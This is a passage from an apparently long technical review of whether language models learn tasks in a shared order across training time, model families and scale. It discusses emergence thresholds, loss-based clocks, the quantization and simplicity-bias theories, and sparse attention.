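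The task counts are more puzzling. The text describes 91 tasks, but the appendix lists only 48 of the 53 simple ones. The tables for the other thresholds use between 93 and 107 tasks, depending on the pair of models, and the learning curves for OLMo-2 1B cover 107, including 11 in a category called "Other". So the correlations seem to include at least 16 tasks that the description leaves out. These tasks are unlikely to have produced the agreement by themselves, but the paper doesn't identify them. Liu and colleagues have published their code and data, so it should be possible to check what the extra tasks are.

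### What happens when the threshold changes

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other definitions of emergence.

| Emergence point | Pairs | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint above 80% accuracy | 45 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| First checkpoint above 50% accuracy | 36 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Above 80% for three checkpoints in a row | 36 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
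| Half of the model's own best accuracy | 36 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best accuracy | 36 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The result barely depends on the choice of absolute threshold, but agreement drops sharply with relative thresholds. For Pythia 1.4B and OLMo-2 13B, agreement almost disappears (0.09 and 0.08).

Their explanation is that an absolute threshold marks the point where the computation needed for a task starts to work, and that tasks reach this point in the same order across models. Relative thresholds miss this point when models differ in strength.

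If differences in strength were the whole explanation, two models of similar strength should still agree under a relative threshold. Some do, using size as a rough guide to strength. The correlations among the three Pythia models are between 0.75 and 0.87 when the threshold is half of the model's best accuracy, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 for an absolute threshold of 50%. But the correlation between OLMo-2 1B and Pythia 1.4B, which are similar in size, falls from 0.91 under the absolute threshold to 0.49 under the relative one. The correlation between Amber and Crystal falls by the same amount, and the one between OLMo-2 7B and 13B falls from 0.87 to 0.56. Differences in strength can't explain much of these drops.

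Run length affects relative thresholds, and the Pythia runs are much shorter than the OLMo ones. This may explain some of the remaining disagreement, including why the Pythia models still agree with each other but not with OLMo-2 1B. It can't explain why OLMo-2 7B and 13B disagree, because Liu and colleagues followed both over the same trillion tokens.

Another explanation is that the two kinds of threshold treat failed tasks differently. Under an absolute threshold, every task that a model never learns ties for last place. Under a relative threshold, a task on which the model only ever gets one lucky answer counts as emerging at the checkpoint where it got that answer. Tasks that both models fail therefore increase the measured agreement under an absolute threshold and add noise under a relative one. If there are many of these tasks, the drop from about 0.8 to 0.5 is partly because the higher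 figure was inflated.

### How much the unlearned tasks add

For each pair of models, Liu and colleagues compare the same number of tasks under all four alternative definitions. This suggests that they kept tasks that failed to emerge, which fits their statement that they tied such tasks for last place. They don't report how many tasks failed to emerge in each model, or how well models agree on the tasks that both learned.

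It is still possible to calculate how much the unlearned tasks could matter. Suppose that two models fail exactly the same tasks, which make up a share f of the suite, and that the Spearman correlation on the tasks they both learn is r. For a large suite, the correlation over all the tasks is then approximately

(3f + (1 − f)²r) / (1 + f + f²).

Setting this equal to 0.81 and solving for r gives the agreement on learned tasks needed to produce Liu and colleagues' average.

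| Share of tasks that neither model learns | Correlation on learned tasks needed for 0.81 overall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81 |
| 13% | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.46 |
| 40% | 0.18 |
| 45% | about 0 |

The 13% row corresponds to the 12 composite tasks built on reversal. These almost certainly belong to the shared tail, because Liu and colleagues dropped composites with nearly flat learning curves from a later analysis and kept 26 of the suite's 38, which is the number left after removing these 12.

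The true share could be far higher, especially for the smaller models. A model with 410 million parameters could plausibly fail to reach 80% on half of a suite that includes translation, vocabulary tests and word problems. If two models failed the same 45% of tasks, they could have learned the other 55% in unrelated orders and still have a correlation of 0.81.

Three results suggest that the tasks models share as unlearned don't produce most of the agreement. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 50% should leave fewer tasks unlearned and so reduce agreement if they did, but agreement rises from 0.82 to 0.86 for the same nine models. Requiring three passes in a row should leave more tasks unlearned, but agreement falls slightly, to 0.79. The highest correlations in the main table, 0.93, are among OLMo-2 7B, OLMo-2 13B and OLMo-3 7B, which probably leave fewer tasks unlearned than the small models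 do.

This evidence is indirect, and the 50% result could also arise because a lower threshold lets more tasks pass at the first checkpoint, where they tie for first place. The models probably share an order for the tasks they learn, but the correlation on those tasks is likely noticeably lower than 0.81. Those tasks matter most for forecasting, since knowing that small models never learn to spell words backwards doesn't help predict what comes next.

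### Composite tasks and their components

Liu and colleagues also checked whether composite tasks emerge after their components. In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite emerged after its components or at the same checkpoint. It emerged before one of its two components in 19 cases, which they call weak inversions, and before both in three (4%), which they call strong inversions. If the three tasks emerged in random order, the composite would come last a third of the time and first a third of the time, so 71% is well above chance and 4% is far below it.

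Liu and colleagues don't explain where the number 76 comes from, though. They planned to count every combination of a composite task, a component and a model, which would have produced hundreds of cases. The suite has only 38 composite tasks, and 76 is twice that.

The rule also counts a case as a success if the composite and its component emerge at the same checkpoint, or if neither ever emerges. A composite that never emerges can't violate the rule, and the 12 reversal tasks seem to be of this kind. If they make up the same share of the 76 cases as they do of the suite, they would account for 24 of the 54 successes, and 30 of the other 52 cases (58%) would be successes. That is still better than chance, but a forecaster who relied on the rule would often be wrong.

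Some of the inversions may come from how Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks. All three strong inversions involve giving the first letter of something. In the simple version, the input is a phrase such as "the cat went up the tree" and the correct output is "t". In the composite versions, the input is a single word, such as "AFGHANISTAN", and the correct output is "a". The composite may be easier because its input is shorter, even though in theory it has an extra step.

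### One run per model

The comparison includes only one training run of each model, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement between models is due to chance. If two runs of the same model with different seeds agreed at only 0.85, an average of 0.81 between different models would be close to the highest we could expect. If they agreed at 0.98, there would be real differences left to explain. The blog post *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* reports that some tasks emerge at random points in training, so chance could matter a lot for individual tasks.

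The repeated Pythia runs would allow this comparison for small models. Testing the ten versions of Pythia 410M on Liu and colleagues' tasks would show how similar the order of learning is across training runs of the same model.

### Longer and longer word sequences

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used those Pythia runs to study word prediction rather than performance on particular tasks. They tracked the probabilities that models assign to ordinary words and compared them with n-gram probabilities, which are simple statistics of the training text. A word's unigram probability is how common it is overall, its bigram probability is how often it follows the previous word, and its 5-gram probability is how often it follows the previous four.

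Their test set for this experiment was about 78,000 words of sentences from the web that did not appear in any of the models' training data. They tested 1,418 combinations of model, seed and checkpoint, with models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. These included the Pythia models, some reproductions of OpenAI's GPT-2, and 18 small models they trained themselves, using six seeds for each of three architectures. The architectures were the transformer, which Pythia and the GPT models also use, Mamba, which is a state-space model, and RWKV, a modern form of recurrent network. Models with the same seed saw the same text in the same order, whatever their architecture.

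The models' predictions first resembled word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, and then the probabilities for longer and longer sequences. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones got worse, especially in larger models. Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in all three architectures, in models of very different sizes, and with two different collections of training text. In their own 18 models, from step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of any two models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even when their architectures differed.

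Unlike Liu and colleagues' data, these results include models that aren't transformers. They also suggest that the random seed makes little difference to a model's overall behaviour, though an average over tens of thousands of words could easily hide a point at which one run has learned a particular skill and another hasn't.

The succession is of limited use for forecasting, because long sequences of words recur less often than short ones and it would be surprising if any model learned them first. The comparison of architectures also covers only the beginning of training. Michaelov and colleagues trained their own models for 4,000 steps of 512 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues' checkpoints are at least 20 billion tokens apart. The evidence that different architectures learn alike therefore comes from a period that the evidence on tasks hardly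 covers.

### School mathematics

*MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model learns skills in the order that a school curriculum teaches them to children. It used 44 skills, from kindergarten to eighth grade, in the Common Core, the mathematics curriculum that 41 US states use. For each skill, the researchers generated problems automatically, used a program to work out the answers, and had GPT-4 turn most of the problems into short stories. Ai2 (2025), the institute behind the OLMo models, notes in an article on the project that mathematics has clear right answers, so tests like these suit the study of emergence.

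Mishra and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia 12B. After 28,000 steps (about 59 billion tokens), the model was best at a kindergarten skill, adding and subtracting within 5. After 57,000 steps (about 120 billion tokens), it scored 37% on that skill. This was still among its best skills, along with two first-grade skills, both simple word problems with numbers up to 20. Around the middle of training, it began improving at a sixth-grade skill, evaluating expressions with exponents.

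So the model started in the same order as schoolchildren, then jumped ahead several grades. This is one run of one model, and only seven of the 44 skills ever reached 30% accuracy, so the other 37 are censored under any higher threshold. Pythia 12B is one of the larger models in Liu and colleagues' comparison, so even a relatively large model can leave many tasks unlearned when the tasks are harder. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 follow-up by Mishra, Poesia and Goodman, which found that mathematical skills emerge in an order that correlates with the human curriculum, even though the training text comes in random order.

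The scores of fully trained models suggest that the jump is not limited to Pythia. All 22 models in Mishra and colleagues' main table, from Google's Gemma 2B to OpenAI's GPT-4o, score higher on the sixth-grade skills than on the fourth- or fifth-grade ones. Their average scores are 78% for sixth grade, 70% for fourth grade and 59% for fifth grade. Language models seem to share a broad order of difficulty, which differs from the order curriculum designers chose.

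The order of individual skills can be reversed between models. Gemma 7B and Microsoft's phi-2 have almost the same overall accuracy, 62% and 63%, but their scores differ widely on two fourth-grade skills. Gemma 7B scores 94% on a skill in arithmetic with large numbers and 19% on comparing two fractions, while phi-2 scores 22% and 90%. If a score of 80% counts as having learned a skill, each model has learned the skill that the other hasn't. Unless one of them learned a skill and later lost it, the two models must have opposite orders for this pair of skills, regardless of how long each was trained.

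Such reversals are compatible with a correlation of 0.81, which allows the order to differ between models for about one pair of tasks in five. But they show that models don't all follow the same path at different speeds. If they did, the more advanced of two models would be at least as good at every skill, apart from measurement error. Mishra and colleagues found that one model beat the other on every skill in only 23% of pairs of models. That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because many strong models score close to 100% on the easiest skills, where tiny differences can go either way. The gaps between Gemma 7B and phi-2 are much too large to explain this way, and a forecaster who used one to predict the other would have got both skills wrong.

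## Evidence across model sizes: does the order by scale match the order by training?

For each ability, the survey by Wei and colleagues lists the smallest fully trained model that had it. If abilities appear in the same order as models get larger and as they train, a forecaster could use either order, and a small model's training run might show which abilities a larger model will add.

### Thresholds are ranges

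The smallest model that succeeds gives only an upper limit on the threshold. The true threshold lies between that model and the next smaller one in the family, which is often much smaller. Wei and colleagues list each model's size and training compute, so readers can calculate these ranges.

| Task | Family | Largest model that failed | Smallest model that succeeded | Compute range (10²² operations) |
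|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| Short arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 2.3 to 12 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 2.3 to 31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 1.3 to 55 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 0.8 to 56 |

GPT-3 succeeded at arithmetic with 13 billion parameters and LaMDA failed with 29 billion, so LaMDA needed at least twice as many. But those two models took almost exactly the same amount of compute to train, because the LaMDA model trained on less than half as much text. LaMDA's compute threshold could therefore be anywhere from about the same as GPT-3's to ten times higher.

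The published MMLU thresholds for the three families are 70, 175 and 280 billion parameters. The ranges in which those thresholds could lie all include 13 to 70 billion, so the three families may have had the same threshold.

PaLM provides firmer evidence that thresholds differ. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks, including logic puzzles and questions in Persian, on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Training this PaLM model also took slightly less compute than training GPT-3 and about half as much as training LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training data, which contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and its splitting of numbers into digits may have helped. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, because it would cost too much.

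None of this shows that the families learn in different orders, because an order ignores absolute timing. The survey has too few pairs of tasks with results from more than one family to show whether the orders match. GPT-3 and Chinchilla agree on one pair, since both passed MMLU but never passed Word in Context. On another pair, GPT-3 passed MMLU but not TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer truthfully, while Gopher first passed both at the same size, 280 billion parameters. GPT-3's failure on TruthfulQA is also weak evidence about the natural order, because the test's questions were chosen to make GPT-3 fail.

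On MMLU, the largest Gopher and Chinchilla models both improved most over their 7-billion-parameter versions in social science and the humanities, and least in science and mathematics. This agreement is a little more encouraging, though the same company built both families.

A larger pool of models gives a different order. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models from 19 families and judged by eye where accuracy took off. They put the threshold at about 3 × 10²² operations for MMLU, 6 × 10²² for a BIG-Bench arithmetic test and 2 × 10²³ for Persian questions. MMLU comes before arithmetic here, whereas GPT-3 learned arithmetic first. The reversal may not be real, because the arithmetic tests differ and Wu and Lo's was multiple-choice. Combining the two records without checking for such differences would muddle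 the order.

### Breakthroughs and steady gains

BIG-Bench's creators proposed two measures of how performance changes with scale, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives the formulas. Both start from the difference between the best and worst scores in a family of models, with a minus sign if the best score comes from a smaller model than the worst. Both then divide by the typical size of the step from one model to the next:

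linearity = difference / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = difference / √(median of the squared steps)

One big jump raises the mean a lot but barely affects the median, so a task with such a jump gets low linearity and high breakthroughness. The four models from the earlier example, which scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, have a breakthroughness of 8.5 but a linearity of only 2.1. If the scores rose from 5% to 90% in three equal steps, both measures would be 3.

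Neither formula uses the distance between model sizes. If a company released models with 1, 2, 4 and 500 billion parameters, steady progress would look like a breakthrough at the largest. The measures can also miss a dip. Five models that score 60%, 40%, 30%, 55% and 85%, in order of size, get about 2.4 on both measures, which looks like ordinary, slightly uneven progress.

Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand instead. Counting the tasks in their lists gives the following totals.

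| What happens as models get larger | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Performance rises smoothly | 58 | 28% |
| Emerges in GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
| Emerges only in PaLM | 42 | 20% |
| Stays at chance in every model | 45 | 21% |
| Above chance, but unrelated to scale | 27 | 13% |
| Performance gets worse | 5 | 2% |
| Too few examples, incomplete results or other | 8 | 4% |

These lists put the 25 tasks that GPT-3 or LaMDA learned ahead of the 42 that only PaLM learned. They can't show whether the order is the same across model families, because each task appears in only one list.

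### Loss as a common clock

Du, Zeng and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that model size and training time matter mainly because they reduce the pretraining loss. In their view, a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly perform equally well on a task if they have the same loss. This holds only if the models share the same training text, tokenization and architecture.

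If each task has its own loss threshold, and a model can do the task once its loss falls below that threshold, then the order by size and the order by training must agree. Loss falls as a model trains, and it is also lower in larger finished models, so in both cases tasks emerge in order from the highest threshold to the lowest.

Du and colleagues also show how to convert a loss threshold into a size. For a fixed amount of training text, loss follows

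L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach, and N₀ and α are constants. A task with loss threshold η therefore emerges at N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α). For illustration, let L∞ be 1.6, N₀ be 10 million and α be 0.25. Tasks with thresholds of 2.4, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8 then emerge at about 24 million, 77 million, 390 million and 6.3 billion parameters. The thresholds are evenly spaced, but each task takes a bigger jump in size than the one before. A task with a threshold below 1.6 never emerges at any size.

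Du and colleagues tested the idea by training models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of questions. The points from the three models fell on the same curve when performance was plotted against loss, but on most tests they did not when it was plotted against compute. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of text, and the points from these mostly fell on shared curves when plotted against loss.

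Performance on eight of the 12 tests improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four tests differ in language, subject and form of answer, yet they tie in the emergence order. A forecaster who knew the loss could predict when the group would start to improve, but not which test would improve first.

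### Checking the clock on other models

The Pythia models suit this comparison because every size was trained on the same text. Du and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints and compared it with published scores on six tests, including school science questions and a word-prediction test. The different sizes again fell on one curve for each test. These results support the idea that loss predicts gradual improvement regardless of model size, but they can't test the claim about thresholds, because even the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K.

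Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, also mostly follow the same curve of performance against loss on six tests. The exception is the largest model, which did worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues took the data from published graphs and suspect that smoothing distorted the early points.

Evidence from a much larger range of sizes also supports the idea. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and share the same training text and tokenization. A model's perplexity strongly predicted its accuracy on 74 multiple-choice BIG-Bench tasks, regardless of its size.

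Xia and colleagues also looked at individual words. If the 1.3-billion-parameter model had stopped improving on a word after a tenth of its training, larger models had also stopped improving on it by then. But smaller models were still improving on many of the words that the 175-billion-parameter model had stopped improving on. They conclude that models of different sizes learn the same phenomena in the same order. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the words that models stop improving on early are mostly prepositions, punctuation and the like, and the trends that Xia and colleagues defined cover only about 60% of words.

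If loss perfectly predicted when a model learns each task, models of different sizes trained on the same text would learn tasks in the same order, apart from measurement error. Liu and colleagues' correlations within model families fall short of this, most clearly between the 1-billion and 13-billion OLMo-2 models (0.72). Some of the gap must come from small tests, widely spaced checkpoints and tasks that only the larger model learns. Chance differences between training runs may account for more, but the repeated Pythia runs in *PolyPythias* (2025) stop at 410 million parameters, so they can't settle this for larger models.

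A direct test would record, for each task in a set, the smallest Pythia model that passes it and the earliest checkpoint at which the largest model passes it, then correlate the two lists. The models and checkpoints already exist. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) evaluated eight Pythia sizes at 18 checkpoints each to study how models retrieve words from earlier in a text.

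Using loss as a clock has practical limits too. Loss depends on the text and the tokenization, so the threshold of 2.2 doesn't apply to another company's model. The order can also depend on which data the loss is measured on. In an experiment with small models on artificial data, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that late in training, loss kept falling on the training data but rose on new data, so loss on new data would have made later checkpoints look earlier. This is less likely in ordinary pretraining, where models see most documents only once.

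### What small models never learn

The clock is no help with tasks that a small model never learns because its loss never falls far enough. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, ask why more training doesn't fix this. They start from a standard formula,

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the rest are constants. More text shrinks only the last term, so a small model is stuck with A/N^α. Suppose that a developer divides the compute for a large model between size and text as efficiently as possible. With the exponents that Huang and colleagues quote (0.46 for size and 0.51 for text), a smaller model with unlimited text could match the large model's loss only if it had at least a quarter as many parameters. They warn that such formulas may not hold at the extremes.

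To find out what the small model misses, Huang and colleagues studied simple networks that learn a mixture of 32 artificial tasks. Each task consists of features, and a network has room for only a limited number of them. They prove that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance to that task.

For example, suppose that a common task makes up 85% of the data and a rare one 15%, and that the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.85, 0.21, 0.09 and 0.05, and the rare task's first two have utilities of 0.15 and 0.04. A network with room for two features learns the common task's top two. One with room for three also learns the rare task's most important feature, but only a network with room for six learns the rare task's second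 feature. Training the networks ten times longer did not reduce the loss.

Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for a number of steps and then showed the network many examples at once, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Small networks learned part of the task but lost it before the next batch, because updates from common tasks overwrote it. Large networks kept most of what they had learned and built on it. Networks did worse as the gap between batches grew, and small ones declined most.

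Huang and colleagues then added two new tasks, comparison and modular addition, to the training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The tasks' frequency ranged from roughly a thousand examples per training step to one every ten steps. Models learned tasks in order of frequency, and only the larger models learned the rare versions. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often aligned with or opposed the update for the added task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they were almost unrelated to it, so ordinary text interfered less with the task.

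According to this theory, the order by size should match the order by training, because utility determines both. Huang and colleagues say they would expect training to pass through features in the same order. Size then determines how far down the list a model gets. This supports the claim of a shared order but limits some forecasts. The tasks a larger model adds never emerged in the smaller one, so forecasters cannot use the smaller model's record to rank them.

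Rare tasks also expose a weakness in using loss to measure training progress. If a task accounts for one token in a million and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss falls by only 0.000005. Two models could therefore have nearly the same loss when only one has learned the task. The common benchmarks that Du and colleagues used would not reveal this.

However, the experiments are small. The largest model has 4 billion parameters, and the two added tasks are three-token puzzles. Huang and colleagues varied complexity only in the artificial networks, because they found it hard to define for tasks in ordinary text. They present their theory as one of several explanations, including that small models can represent less and that they learn more slowly from each example.

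### Tasks that get worse before they get better

Everything so far assumes that performance rises with scale. On some tasks it falls, which researchers call inverse scaling, and on others it falls and then recovers, which they call U-shaped scaling. Wu and Lo describe the usual explanation, that the task contains an easier "distractor" task. NeQA, for example, negates ordinary multiple-choice questions. Models that can answer the original question but miss the "not" do worse than guessing, while sufficiently large models learn to handle the negation.

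Wu and Lo sorted the questions in six benchmarks with emergent abilities, including MMLU, by how well models below the emergence threshold did on them. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled out, which could explain why overall accuracy stayed flat until the threshold.

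Three Pythia models of increasing size illustrate this on single questions. Each figure is the probability a model assigned to the correct one of four answer options.

| Question | Correct answer | 70 million parameters | 160 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these is made from cacao seeds? | Chocolate | 37% | 71% | 32% |
| Light reflecting from a smooth surface undergoes a change in... | None of these | 11% | 2% | 18% |

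With a threshold of 50%, the chocolate question emerges at 160 million parameters, but the 1-billion model can't answer it.

Part of this pattern may come from sorting the questions by the models' results. If small models are only guessing, some questions will still look easy and others hard by chance, and sorting them will produce groups whose trends offset each other. Wu and Lo did not find the pattern on three benchmarks where accuracy rises steadily, which suggests that it is not purely an artefact. But when they measured accuracy instead of probability, the U-shape on hard questions mostly disappeared, and accuracy fell to nearly zero and stayed there.

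When the score on a whole task dips as models grow, the emergence point depends on the definition. In the earlier example of five models scoring 60%, 40%, 30%, 55% and 85%, the smallest model passes the 50% threshold, the next two fail and the last two pass. The usual definition, the first model to pass, would put the task among the earliest to emerge. A better rule for forecasting would be the smallest model that passes along with every larger one, which is the fourth. This rule needs results from larger models, so a forecaster can't apply it to a family that is still growing.

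Wei and colleagues report three different relationships between model size and performance on TruthfulQA. They give it an emergence point of 280 billion parameters in Gopher, report that GPT-3 models repeated more human falsehoods as they got larger, and list it among the BIG-Bench tasks whose scores are unrelated to scale.

Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks and found that only five (2%) got worse with scale. Another 27 had no relation to scale, so 15% of the tasks had no meaningful emergence point, not counting those that no model could do. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Wu and Lo count the tasks on which accuracy dips and then recovers, and Wu and Lo doubt that every emergent task follows their pattern. The 2% comes from models from 2022 and earlier, and performance on some of those five tasks may since have started to improve with scale.

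## Why models might share an order

An order that ten open models share may not hold for the next one, depending on what produces it. Researchers have proposed four main causes: how often the training text requires a skill, whether the skill builds on others, how simple it is, and how hard it is to find during training. Each would preserve the order in a new model under different conditions.

### Common skills first

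*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network learns many small, separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, such as the ability to continue a numbered sequence. At any moment, the network either has a quantum or lacks it. A well-trained network should first learn the quanta that reduce the loss most. In the simplest version of the theory, every quantum helps equally on the text where it applies, so the network learns quanta in order of how often they apply. A larger network, or one trained for longer, learns more quanta in the same order.

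The theory also explains how sudden gains can add up to a smooth loss curve. Suppose that the kth most common quantum is useful on a share p_k of the text, and that these shares follow a power law,

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)),

where α is a positive constant. If a network has learned the first n quanta, the loss that further learning could remove comes from all the others. Adding up their shares from n onwards gives roughly n^(−α)/α, so

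L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^(−α),

where L_n is the loss after n quanta and L_∞ is the loss after all of them. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size N of the network, and the removable loss falls as N^(−α). If a network has to meet a quantum τ times to learn it, the last one it learns from D examples is the one for which D × p_n = τ. Then n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the removable loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

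Michaud and colleagues measured a size exponent α of 0.083 for the six smallest Pythia models they tested, but a seventh, larger model did not fit the trend. With this exponent, the frequency of the kth quantum falls as k^(−1.083). If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the tenth takes about 12 times as long as the first and the hundredth about 150 times as long. Doubling the number of quanta learned would reduce the removable loss by less than 6%, so a forecaster who watched only the loss would see little sign of the new skills.

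Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on small networks that learned 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits of a binary string was odd. The networks learned individual tasks suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly.

On most tokens of real text, the loss of the Pythia models improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, which Michaud and colleagues attribute to tokens that need several quanta. They also looked for quanta directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the weights of the smallest Pythia model. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, while the theory implies −1.08. Since they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, this is only weak support for the theory. They say their riskiest assumption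 is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

They suggest forecasting a capability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. By the same logic, a new model should acquire skills in the same order if its training text calls for them at similar rates. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that training on the same text again does not supply new rare skills, so model size and the amount of unique text both limit how far through the order a model gets.

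The close agreement between Amber and Crystal is hard for this theory to explain, because their training texts were so different. Either predicting each text requires Liu and colleagues' simple tasks at similar rates, or something other than frequency also shapes the order. Counting how often the tasks are needed in each text would help show which is true.

### Frequency fixes the order better than the dates

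The time to learn a rare task also depends on the optimiser, the rule that changes the weights using the gradient, which is the direction of change that would reduce the loss fastest. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two puzzles, one ten times as common as the other. The rare puzzle took only about twice as long to learn, not ten times as long, as it would have if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency.

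Three optimisers gave different results in a simplified model with two tasks. Under plain gradient descent, the time to learn the rare task was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. Another optimiser uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and changes every weight by the same amount. The common task determines nearly all of those signs until the network has learned it, and then the rare task determines them, so the rare task took about twice as long as the common one however rare it was. Adam, a popular optimiser, gave results between these two.

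A further simplification in *Physics of Skill Learning* gives u_i = C^(p_i) at every moment, where u_i is the share of task i that the network still has to learn, p_i is the task's frequency, and C starts at 1 and falls towards 0 during training. If one task makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, the network has learned 23% of the rare task by the time it has learned 90% of the common one. The more common task is always ahead, so the learning curves never cross and every absolute threshold gives the same order. The optimiser affects how far apart in time the tasks reach a threshold, but not their order. However, this model assumes that the tasks are independent and equally hard to learn.

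### Parts before wholes

A model that can't translate "hola" should not be able to translate it and spell the result backwards. Liu and colleagues summarise two theories about skills that combine other skills. Chen and colleagues (2023) represent skills as a graph, with an arrow from skill A to skill B if training on A reduces the data a model needs to learn B. They use the graph to choose training data, mainly for post-training. Arora and Goyal (2023) conclude that as a model's loss falls, it improves at individual skills and at combinations of them at the same time.

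These theories make different predictions. An arrow from A to B in the graph suggests that A should emerge before B. If combinations of skills improve at the same rate as their parts, there is no reason to expect the combinations to emerge much later.

Like a long answer scored by exact match, a composite task can emerge late because it offers more chances to fail. If errors at each step are independent, a model needs about 89% accuracy on each step of a two-step task to reach 80% on the whole, and about 93% on each step of a three-step task. Models therefore tend to reach a fixed threshold of 80% on the parts first, even if learning the parts doesn't make the whole easier to learn.

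Composition gives only a partial order. It puts translation before the combined task of translating and then capitalising, but it doesn't determine whether translation comes before addition. Where it applies, the order should hold for models of any size and with any training text, as long as they build the whole task from its parts. A model that finds a shortcut to the whole task can learn it before the parts, which may explain some of the inversions that Liu and colleagues found.

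### Simple patterns first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simpler functions before more complex ones. Liu et al. cite work on it by Saxe et al. (2014) and Nakkiran et al. (2019), among others. Saxe et al. studied deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by several layers of weights in turn.

The smallest such network has two weights, u and v, and computes output = u × v × input. Suppose that the correct output is s × input. Gradient descent changes u at a rate of v(s − uv) and v at a rate of u(s − uv), so each weight learns slowly while the other is small. If the two start out equal, their product a = uv follows

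da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The learning curve for each pattern has a long plateau followed by a fast rise. A pattern of strength s takes ln((s − a₀)/a₀)/(2s) units of time to reach half of its final value, where a₀ is its starting value. With a₀ = 0.001, that is 1.9 units for a pattern of strength 2, 3.5 for strength 1 and 6.2 for strength 0.5. A network that learns several unrelated patterns in this way learns them one by one, starting with the strongest.

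"Simple" in this example means that a pattern accounts for a lot of the relationship between inputs and outputs. A pattern that is more common in the training data is simpler in this sense, so simplicity and frequency are partly the same cause. Michaelov and colleagues found that models progress from single-word frequencies to longer and longer word sequences. This order fits both explanations, since longer sequences are more complex and rarer.

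If simplicity produces the order, the order should hold across many models, because the bias toward simplicity comes from the training method and not from a particular text. But the theory is hard to use for prediction. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers often leave simplicity vague, and that measures of a function's complexity don't measure a task's complexity. Their models learned to change the case of letters before they learned to form plurals. Changing case may seem simpler in hindsight, but without a measure of task simplicity, nobody could have used the theory to predict that order.

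### Patterns that are hard to find

Some tasks may emerge late because the network is slow to learn which tokens matter. Transformers use attention, which gives each earlier token a weight when the model predicts the next one. At the start of training these weights are about equal, so if the answer depends on one token out of 1,000, that token gets about a thousandth of the weight. To solve the task, the model needs sparse attention, which concentrates the weight on a few tokens.

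Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a task in which a model sees T random vectors of d numbers each and has to transform only the last one in a fixed way. The model must learn where to look and also what to do with what it finds there. The transformation improves slowly at first, because the right vector gets only 1/T of the weight. The attention doesn't improve until the transformation starts to work. After that, each speeds up the other and the loss drops suddenly. The length of the plateau before the drop is approximately

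(T√d / 2) × ln(ε T√d),

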